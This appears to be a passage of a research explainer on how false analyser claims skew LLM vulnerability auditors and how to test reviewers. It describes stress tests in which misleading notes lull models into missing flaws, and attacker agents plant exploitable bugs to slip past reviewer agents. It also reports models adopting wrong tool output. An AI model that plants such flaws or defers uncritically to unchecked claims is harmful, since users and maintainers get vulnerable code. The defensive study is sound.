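In a preprint, Liu and Gao tested whether models notice such mistakes. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 PrimeVul pairs, using eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Other researchers had already shown models a one-line earlier verdict or had hidden fabricated tool reports in comments. In Liu and Gao's tests, each note makes a claim about a particular operation, which the model can check against the code.

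### Notes on a missing bounds check

This function looks up one of 256 settings, numbered 0 to 255:

```c
1  int get_setting(int id) {
2      if (id > 255)
3          return -1;
4      return settings[id];
5  }
```

Like the guard in the Android audio driver, line 2 rejects large numbers but lets negative ones through. If `id` is −1, the code therefore reads memory before the start of the array. The fixed version changes line 2 to `if (id < 0 || id > 255)`.

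For each risky operation, such as an array access, a division or a release of memory, Liu and Gao's analyser reports the guards and any concern, meaning something the function itself doesn't guarantee. For line 4, the guard is that `id` is at most 255 and the concern is that `id` may be negative. In the fixed version, the guard covers both limits and the concern disappears. The analyser checks each function in isolation, so it would report the same concern even if every caller passed a valid number.

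The models audited the functions under six conditions, which differed only in the notes.

| Notes | What the model would receive for `get_setting` | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the code | 374 |
| All true | Every note from the analyser | 374 |
| Relevant, true | Only notes about operations near the fix, here line 4 | 189 |
| Irrelevant, true | Only concerns about operations elsewhere (this function is too short to have any) | 183 |
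| False assurance | Vulnerable version only: a claim that line 3 checks for a negative `id` | 83 |
| False alarm | Fixed version only: a claim that nothing rules out a negative `id` | 97 |

The counts are for the main study set of 187 pairs. The other 729 pairs served for replication and for testing remedies.

The false notes are fairly easy to disprove. Line 3 contains only `return -1;`, so a model that looked there would find no check. Models might accept wrong guarantees from real tools more often, since those may be harder to disprove. On the other hand, the prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which may have made the models more trusting overall. That description applied equally to assurances and alarms, so it can't easily explain a difference between the two.

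### Why true notes barely helped

The project originally explored whether static analysis could correct a model's misreadings of code. In the pilot experiment with short Python programs, however, none of deepseek-chat's 337 claims about program structure was wrong, so a tool that checked them would have had nothing to correct. Liu and Gao also checked 920 of the model's claims about values in a particular run, and only about 1% were wrong, for example because the model miscounted a length.

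The analyser's notes didn't help much with the pilot's 30 pairs of C/C++ functions either, raising the model's score only from 10 correct pairs to 11. When the model had to work through the notes as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it called more functions safe once it had finished the list. Some models also dismissed more real bugs when BugLens, the filter for kernel warnings, made them collect the checks on a variable first.

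The model's errors therefore seem to be mostly errors of judgement. In `get_setting`, such a model would read the check on line 2 correctly but not assess whether it is enough. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and ordinary benchmark programs. Even if the 337 claims were independent, a true error rate of nearly 1% could have produced no errors. Bernstein and colleagues also showed that models can misread simple code when it resembles a famous algorithm, a failure these benchmarks were not designed to test.

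In the main study, models also gained little from correct facts. Showing every true note raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). Showing only the relevant notes raised it by 6 points, which was still not significant, and notes about other operations had no effect. Liu and Gao think relevant notes help mainly by pointing to the right operation. An auditor couldn't select notes this way, because the researchers used the fix to decide which ones were relevant.

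Reasoning before answering didn't help the same model tell the two versions apart either. Without notes or reasoning, it flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and, judging from the published totals, about 27% of the fixed ones. With reasoning, it flagged 78% and about 60%, so the gap stayed at about 18 points.

### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao compared a false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function to isolate the false note's effect. The table gives the results for the first four configurations.

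| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurance | Fixed code cleared, true notes | Fixed code cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with them (p = 0.012). The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but not significant, because that model audited only 29 of these functions. Of seven models tested later, four lost a significant 13 to 19 points, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lost the most.

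False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. In two of them, accuracy was significantly higher with a false claim that the guard was missing than with a true note listing the guard.

The other two models in the table flag most functions whatever the notes contain, which may be why they seem immune to false assurances. On a later set of 300 pairs, one of them, qwen-plus, found 89% of the flaws with true notes and 78% with false assurances. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets, deepseek-chat and qwen-plus each lost about 8 points. They had not planned this calculation, but for these two models it is probably a better guide than the largest drop of 19 points.

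More capable models don't necessarily rely less on a tool's output. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents with a different kind of tool, a neural network that classifies items using the links between them. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and the stronger models did so more completely.

### How far a false note moves a verdict

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference. If a model already flags nearly every fixed function, a false alarm can hardly lower its accuracy, however much the model believes the alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

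assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The first shift is calculated on vulnerable functions and the second on fixed ones. A negative shift means the false note moved verdicts away from its claim.

For a rough example, take deepseek-chat in the table and treat every wrong answer as a wrong verdict. False assurances raised its "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions from 25% to 36%, a shift of +0.11. False alarms lowered its "vulnerable" verdicts on fixed functions from 33% to 21%, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. (A few answers contained no verdict, so the exact figure is a little different.)

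If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero. Shahriar and colleagues found roughly that pattern with author names and task wording. Here, the asymmetry averaged +0.13 across the first four configurations.

Liu and Gao had devised the measure after seeing those results, so they wrote down a hypothesis and an analysis plan before testing seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. They published the plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote it.

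About two thirds of the +0.16 comes from models accepting false assurances, with an average shift of +0.11. The rest comes from false alarms that backfired, with a shift of −0.06. The seventh model, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions under every condition, and neither kind of false note had an effect on it.

### Why an assurance ends the search

The models' answers suggest an explanation. When a model reads a note that the fixed `get_setting` lacks a check for negative numbers, it looks for one in the code, finds it on line 2 and dismisses the note. A note that the vulnerable version has this check gives the model no reason to look further, so it tends to repeat the claim as fact and move on to another operation.

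The rates at which models disputed the notes fit this account. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. These figures come from a phrase search, which misses some disputes. When two language models checked a sample of answers from the three DeepSeek configurations, the rates were 70 to 81% for alarms and 43 to 50% for assurances. An exception is qwen-plus, which disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

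A false assurance may simply be harder to disprove than a false alarm, because a model can reject the alarm by finding one check but has to establish that no check exists to reject the assurance. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat directly whether each claim was true. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually disprove an assurance when asked. Difficulty still seems to play some part. Many functions had several false claims, and the model rejected all of them in 48 of 57 fixed functions but in only 36 of the 57 matching vulnerable ones.

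In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the true concerns, but only 2% of the true guarantees. A model asked to check alarms may therefore dismiss valid ones. In the study of Android kernel warnings, filters that let a model make the final decision often dismissed real bugs.

Models can also notice a problem with a tool's result and still use it, so failing to look can't fully explain these errors for every tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a calculation tool and secretly changed its results. The models passed on the wrong number about 36% of the time. Two of them had visible reasoning, which mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the cases where they adopted the wrong number.

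The kind of task probably matters too. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models writing code tended to follow an analyser's warnings too readily, sometimes breaking the program by removing behaviour that the task required. A model writing code can clear a warning by changing the code, while a model auditing code has to decide whether the warning is right.

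Liu and Gao acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated their explanation directly. Training that makes models agreeable might also lead them to favour a claim that leaves them less work to do.

### Automation bias in people

People also rely too much on automated aids, a tendency called automation bias. It causes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's wrong advice.

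Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in 120 medical students who used simulated prescribing software. Each case included one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. Students without alerts missed it 49% of the time. When the software was supposed to catch errors but gave no alert for the dangerous medicine, they missed it 78% of the time. The same faulty software also warned against a safe medicine, and students left that medicine out in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts.

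When the software gave no alert, the students trusted it much as the models trusted an assurance. But the students also followed false alarms, which the models mostly didn't, so the comparison with automation bias fits only half of Liu and Gao's results. One possible reason is that a student had to open a drug reference to disprove an alert, whereas the guard was already in the code the model was given. The students may also have felt safer leaving out a medicine than overriding a warning.

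An automated report can narrow where code reviewers look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor issues than when they worked alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Most of the planted issues concerned code quality, not security. Still, if a wrong guarantee makes a model skip a line, a person reading the model's report may well skip it too.

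### When the warning is missing

Liu and Gao created a false assurance by replacing the true concern about an operation with a false guarantee. The model could therefore have missed the flaw because it lost a correct warning or because it received a false claim.

Two of their results suggest that the lost warning matters. Accurate, relevant notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by about 6 points over no notes, although this gain wasn't significant. When the researchers deleted every guarantee from the notes, including the false ones, detection did not recover. However, the shortened notes still listed the operation with no concern beside it, which may in itself have suggested that it was safe.

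Testing a model on the same functions with false assurances and with no notes would show how much harm the false assurances do. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) made this kind of comparison for agents using other tools and found that persistently misleading results could leave an agent worse off than one that received no evidence.

Many analysers report only problems, so an auditor often has to decide what the absence of a warning means. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular analysers with human judgement on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed to test for one type of weakness, and 39% of the programs had that weakness. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%.

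Those figures imply that about three in ten of the programs that either tool passed were vulnerable. The share should be lower in ordinary code, where fewer programs are vulnerable to begin with. But an LLM reviewer that treated a clean report as a guarantee would often have been wrong about these programs.

### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to get models to check the assurances in them. The table shows how six of these changed the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when the notes contained false assurances. An asterisk marks a change the paper reports as statistically significant.

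| Change to the notes or procedure | Functions | Change in flaws found, points |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the code before relying on a note | Study set | +11 |
| Present guarantees as claims to verify | Study set | +18* |
| Present guarantees as claims to verify | Held-out set | +8 |
| Check claims in a separate call, withhold refuted ones | Development set | +6 |
| Check claims in a separate call, show refuted ones | Development set | +13* |
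| Check claims in a separate call, show refuted ones | Final test set | +12* |
| Judge the code first, then reconsider with the notes | Development set | +5 |
| Judge first, and also check claims separately | Development set | +6 |

The remaining two had no effect on false assurances. One deleted all guarantees, which also lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. The other printed the source line next to each note that cited it. For `get_setting`, this would have put `return -1;` beside the false claim that line 3 checks for negative numbers.

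Presenting guarantees as claims to verify initially looked like the best of four remedies, with p = 0.001 after correction for testing several. But Liu and Gao had chosen it using the same functions that produced this result, so part of its success was probably luck. On new functions it gained ten detections and lost five, which is not a significant difference. False assurances also did less damage on those functions, so there was less to recover. A team that tries several prompts on one set of code and keeps the best can easily overestimate that prompt for the same reason.

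The researchers then developed their remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one once on another set. In this remedy, a separate call checks every claim and quotes the code that confirms or contradicts it. The reviewer receives the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicts. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). Accuracy with true notes stayed the same across 338 functions, so the model had not simply become more likely to flag everything. The tests of defences in *ALIBI* had no such control, although its isolation method also moved part of the work into a separate call.

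Showing the model the refuted guarantees worked better than hiding them. A refuted guarantee reveals that a check is missing, which the model would otherwise have to detect itself.

The gain was smaller for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, and not significant (p = 0.13). Its detection rate with true notes also fell by 5 points, again not significantly. If both estimates are accurate, the extra call would help qwen-plus only when nearly half of the assurances it received were false.

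Instructions within a single prompt have also helped only modestly with other tools. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls, the models adopted wrong calculations 30% of the time instead of 40%.

All these audits covered single C/C++ functions, most no longer than 150 lines, and the models could not open other files. In a real project the guarantee may depend on a caller, as with the parser in *ALIBI*, and a model shown only one function can't confirm or refute it. The separate check also doubles the number of model calls. Checking only the guarantees, not the concerns, might reduce that number, but nobody has tested this. When asked directly, deepseek-chat rarely rejected a true guarantee, but it rejected almost half of the true concerns.

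## Reviewers that run the code, and how to test a reviewer

Liu and Gao's models could only read the functions they received. A coding agent can also build the program and run it on an input of its choice. The Oniguruma example included a false comment that the parser always creates the "then" branch. A reviewer able to run the library could try a pattern that lacks this branch, and a crash would show that the comment is false.

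### An experiment that execution decides

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that could build and run code but had no web access. An attacker agent did maintenance work on one of 14 open-source C/C++ libraries. It had to add an exploitable memory-safety flaw and write a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw. A second agent reviewed the change without seeing the proof of concept. Its prompt stated that most changes are safe and asked it to reject and repair any that added or left an exploitable memory flaw.

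Six models acted as attackers: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6-Sol, Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The reviewers were Claude Code, with either Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol.

A separate program graded the results by running the proof of concept on three versions of the code. An attack was valid only if it crashed the attacked version and not the version without the attack. The reviewer caught the attack if the reviewer's final code still built and no longer crashed. Its verdict and explanation did not count, so a reviewer that rejected a change but left the flaw in place failed. The researchers detected crashes with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and stops it when it accesses memory it shouldn't.

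In some tests, the reviewer received a single commit from an attacker that had either the task description alone or the description and the project's own fix. In other tests, it received a stretch of 50 to 199 commits from the project's history. The table shows how often the attack still worked after review.

| What the reviewer received | Valid attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
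| One commit, attacker had the task only | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One commit, attacker also had the real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| 50 to 199 commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| All | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% |

Overall, Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. (A few reviews count as neither, for example because the reviewer broke the build or undid the whole change.)

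These rates measure detection and repair together, which is harder than flagging a function. But the study didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, which would be the equivalent of a false positive rate. The grader also didn't check that repaired code still worked, so a reviewer could still get credit if it stopped an attack by removing a feature.

The missing rate matters most for GPT-6-Sol. The Claude reviewers approved about four in five of the attacks they missed. GPT-6-Sol rejected the change in 79% of its misses but edited the wrong code, and in about 90% of these cases its report never named the planted code. If a project had discarded every rejected change instead of merging GPT-6-Sol's repair, at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks (2%) would have got through. But a reviewer that rejects bad changes for the wrong reasons may also reject many good ones.

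### Why a passing test suite is weak evidence

In one review of xz, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of the project's tests with AddressSanitizer, along with about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing, which tests a program on automatically generated inputs. Nothing failed, so Sonnet 5 approved the change without ever opening the commits that contained the flaw. Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol caught the same attack.

Yang and colleagues compared what the reviewers did when they missed an attack with what they did when they caught one. The table gives the share of reviews.

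| Behaviour | Sonnet 5, missed | Sonnet 5, caught | Opus 4.8, missed | Opus 4.8, caught | GPT-6-Sol, missed | GPT-6-Sol, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote no test input of its own | 60% | 27% | 74% | 65% | 52% | 15% |
| Ran the project's test suite | 27% | 19% | 14% | 7% | 57% | 33% |
| Built or ran no code | 16% | 2% | 43% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

All three reviewers ran the project's tests more often in the reviews where they missed the attack, and in most of those reviews the tests passed. A project's tests cover the mistakes its developers have already thought of, so they can easily miss a new flaw. Of the behaviours the researchers measured, writing a new test input correlated most strongly with catching the attack. They recommend that reviewers test changed code with their own inputs.

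The figures don't prove that this would help. A reviewer that already suspects a line is more likely to write a test for it, so the suspicion may explain the figures. The researchers suggest five defences but tested none of them. They saved every attack, so they could rerun the same reviews with one defence added.

Running code also can't help with lines the reviewer never reads. In the long histories, Sonnet 5 had read none of the planted lines in 38% of its misses, and GPT-6-Sol had read none in 36%. Of 143 of these attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when given only the relevant commits and 80% when given the full history. The drop looks more like limited attention than bias. Claims in the commit messages had no detectable effect on which attacks survived, although some Claude reviews repeated the attacker's justification.

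A second reviewer from another company helped. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and only 28 of the 1,088 got past all three reviewers. This is more encouraging than Bernstein and colleagues' finding that a pattern chosen to fool one company's model usually fools the others. But GPT-6-Sol usually catches 91%, so the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed were harder than average for it too.

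### What frontier models found in 2026

Models that can run code have also found many flaws that nobody planted. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed in 2025. The Anthropic researchers scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. They partly credit "task verifiers", tools that show an agent whether it has reached its goal.

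Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a test for each suspected bug and runs it. Mozilla had earlier tried models such as GPT-4 that only read the code, but these raised too many false alarms to be practical. Using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the newer system found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, and fuzzers had missed at least one for years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

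False alarms almost disappeared. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security, in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), that the team had seen fewer than 15. Most arose because the agent had changed a precondition, such as a test setting, to trigger the bug. He said memory errors are especially easy to confirm because AddressSanitizer either reports an error or doesn't. If it doesn't, the system has the agent keep working.

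OpenAI announced larger numbers in November. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Cyber model flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,726 of them. For 948, it helped develop an exploit that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox about half a year after Mozilla's work with Mythos, though some of those may be in newer code.

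Reviewers that can do this are useful. But a list of their discoveries isn't enough to calculate their recall, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or the kernel contained when the models searched them.

### What a crash proves

As with the kernel warnings, a reviewer can prove a flaw with a single input, but the code is safe only if it handles every input safely. If the code runs without crashing, the reviewer has ruled out a crash only for the input they tried.

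Running the code therefore removes almost all false alarms, because a reviewer that wrongly flags a function tries to crash it, fails and drops the finding. But if a false comment leads the reviewer to judge a vulnerable function safe, it writes no test and the error goes uncorrected. Cursor and GitHub Copilot failed in this way on Bernstein and colleagues' altered functions, which they could have run but didn't.

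Curl, a data-transfer tool and library that billions of devices use, shows how little a clean result can mean. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May in which Mythos reviewed curl's 178,000 lines by reading the source code. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team checked them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. The report also said that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and that this was consistent with curl being one of the most heavily tested C programs.

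In June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, which Stenberg called a project record. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* dates one of them to March 2001, so it was in the code that Mythos had scanned. The flaw could let a reused connection bypass authentication, and the Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered. AISLE (2026), which sells a rival scanner, claims to have found the flaw. Another of the 18 was a double free, a memory-safety flaw, in authentication code. The scan missed that too if it was already there in early May.

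A note at the top of the Mythos report called curl one of the most tested C programs and predicted that a search of its most-used code would probably find nothing. Like the reputation cues that Shahriar and colleagues tested, the note gives a reason other than the code itself to expect the code to be safe. Nobody has compared this scan with one in which the model didn't know the project's history, so the expectation may have made no difference.

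The same thing happened in August. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes a post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. A day later Stenberg had 29 reports from AISLE. AISLE (2026) said in an October press release that 28 of the reports were valid and led to 24 CVEs. Fort is AISLE's chief scientist and the company has an interest in the comparison, but curl's own announcements also show that many flaws remained. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that one of the flaws to be fixed in October was serious enough to bring the release forward.

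In November, Anthropic's own scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with code to reproduce them (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of them as low severity. A claimed vulnerability may turn out to be an ordinary bug, as one did in May. Still, the empty list in August clearly did not mean there was nothing left to report.

### The limits of testing and symbolic execution

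The Android audio driver shows why the choice of input matters. A tester might try counts of −1, 0, 16 and 17, and all four tests would pass. The driver rejects 17, and −1 stays −1 when converted to a 32-bit number, so the loop doesn't run. Only a count below −2,147,483,648 can cause the overflow.

A fuzzer that picked 64-bit counts at random would trigger the bug about a quarter of the time, but it would first have to reach the driver, which needs the right hardware or a good imitation of it. A write past the end of an array may also damage other data without stopping the program, so the tester needs a tool like AddressSanitizer to detect it.

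Other flaws appear only when a field holds one exact value. If the field is 32 bits long, a random input triggers the bug once in about 4.3 billion tries, so 800,000 tries would have about a 0.02% chance of finding it. Modern fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new code, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* notes that some code is harder to fuzz than the rest, which leaves coverage uneven.

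Symbolic execution avoids guessing. The tool treats the input as an unknown, *v*, and follows the program while it collects the conditions on *v* along each path. To overflow the array in the audio driver, *v* has to meet two conditions:

- *v* ≤ 16, so that it passes the guard;
- the last 32 bits of *v*, read as a signed number, are greater than 16.

A program called a constraint solver then looks for a value that meets both, such as −4,294,967,279. If the solver proves that no such value exists, that path is safe for every input, which no amount of ordinary testing can show.

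The difficulty is the number of paths. A function with 30 independent if statements has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop adds another path for each possible number of repetitions. Tools therefore stop at some limit, so "no problem found" covers only the paths they explored. Some conditions, such as those in cryptographic code, are too hard for the solver. The tool needs simplified models of the operating system and other outside code, and EVIDENT checks its harnesses because a wrong model can make a real flaw look impossible.

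Both methods also need a definition of failure. AddressSanitizer provides one for memory errors, and CyberDual covers only these because other flaws would need their own tests. The function that lets any user of a site cancel another user's payment never crashes, so a tester has to know who may cancel a payment before a run can reveal the problem. The 25-year-old flaw in curl is similar, since a program that reuses the wrong connection can keep working normally.

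For the same reason, a team shouldn't treat a finding as false just because the agent couldn't reproduce it. GPT-6 Cyber didn't reproduce 582 of its 2,308 potential kernel flaws. Some are surely mistakes, but others could be real flaws that are hard to trigger.

Running code costs money, and it needs an isolated machine because the code may be hostile. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost of OpenAI's kernel work at about $1.2 million, or $1,280 for each flaw exploited. People still have to assess the results. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that the curl project needs hours to days for each report, and longer for better ones. He says AI is good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security.

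### A procedure for testing a reviewer

A team can measure how much an irrelevant or false claim changes its reviewer's verdicts. The studies of comments, authors and tool notes suggest a way to do this whether or not the reviewer runs code.

1. Collect pairs of vulnerable and fixed code from software like the team's own, and where possible run both versions to confirm that only one fails. Prefer flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but couldn't rule out that it had seen some of them in training.
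2. Choose one claim, such as "an earlier review found no problems", and a neutral sentence of about the same length. Keep the code, the rest of the prompt, the tools and the answer format the same. Repeat the test with a second wording, in case the first is unusual.
3. Run every version several times under each condition, in a fresh session each time. The repeated neutral runs show how often verdicts change for no reason.
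4. Record the verdict, the location and the stated reason. Someone who doesn't know which claim the reviewer saw should compare the reason with the known flaw. If the reviewer can run code, record whether it wrote its own test.
5. Compare recall, the false positive rate and the share of flaws named correctly. Count each pair once in the statistics, because ten runs on one pair are not ten independent pairs.

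The team can use the same method to test a defence, such as hiding pull request text or checking each claim in a separate call. The team should use new pairs for the final test, as Liu and Gao did.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team uses 100 pairs to test how the claim "an earlier review found no problems" affects a reviewer. With the neutral sentence, the reviewer has 80% recall and a 30% false positive rate. With the claim, recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 12%.

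| | Neutral sentence | Reassuring claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Vulnerable functions missed | 20 | 40 |
| Fixed functions flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Fixed functions cleared | 70 | 88 |
| Total flags | 110 | 72 |
| Precision | 73% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 74% |
| Vulnerable share of cleared functions | 22% | 31% |

The claim doubles the number of missed flaws, from 20 to 40. But developers who see only the flags would think the reviewer had improved, because they have 38 fewer flags to read, false alarms have fallen by 60%, and a larger share of the remaining flags are correct. The 20 extra missed flaws are in functions that the reviewer cleared, which nobody is checking. Accuracy falls by only one point because the drop in false alarms almost offsets the extra missed flaws.

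The claim would even raise accuracy in ordinary code, where few functions are vulnerable. If 30 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and the same rates apply, the reviewer misses 6 flaws and raises 291 false alarms with the neutral sentence, for an accuracy of 70%. With the claim, it misses 12 flaws and raises about 116 false alarms, for an accuracy of 87%. A team that chose its prompt by accuracy, or by how many alerts developers complained about, would choose the prompt that misses twice as many flaws.

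Signal detection theory helps to show what has changed. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. This gives 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 with the neutral sentence and 0.25 − (−1.17) = 1.43 with the claim (the last digits differ slightly because of rounding). The reviewer can tell vulnerable code from fixed code about as well as before, but it now needs more evidence before it flags anything. If recall had fallen to 60% while the false positive rate stayed at 30%, d′ would have dropped to 0.78. That result would suggest that the claim had hidden real flaws from the reviewer without making it more cautious about flagging in general.

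The team also needs to know that the change isn't noise. Suppose that, by majority vote over the repeated runs, adding the claim leads the reviewer to miss 24 flaws it had found and find 4 it had missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The stated reasons show how many of the lost flags had named the real flaw. Suppose 48 of the 80 flags in the neutral condition named it. If 46 of the 60 flags in the condition with the claim also name it, most of the lost flags would have sent an auditor to the wrong place. If only 28 do, the auditor has lost 20 findings that would have led to a fix.
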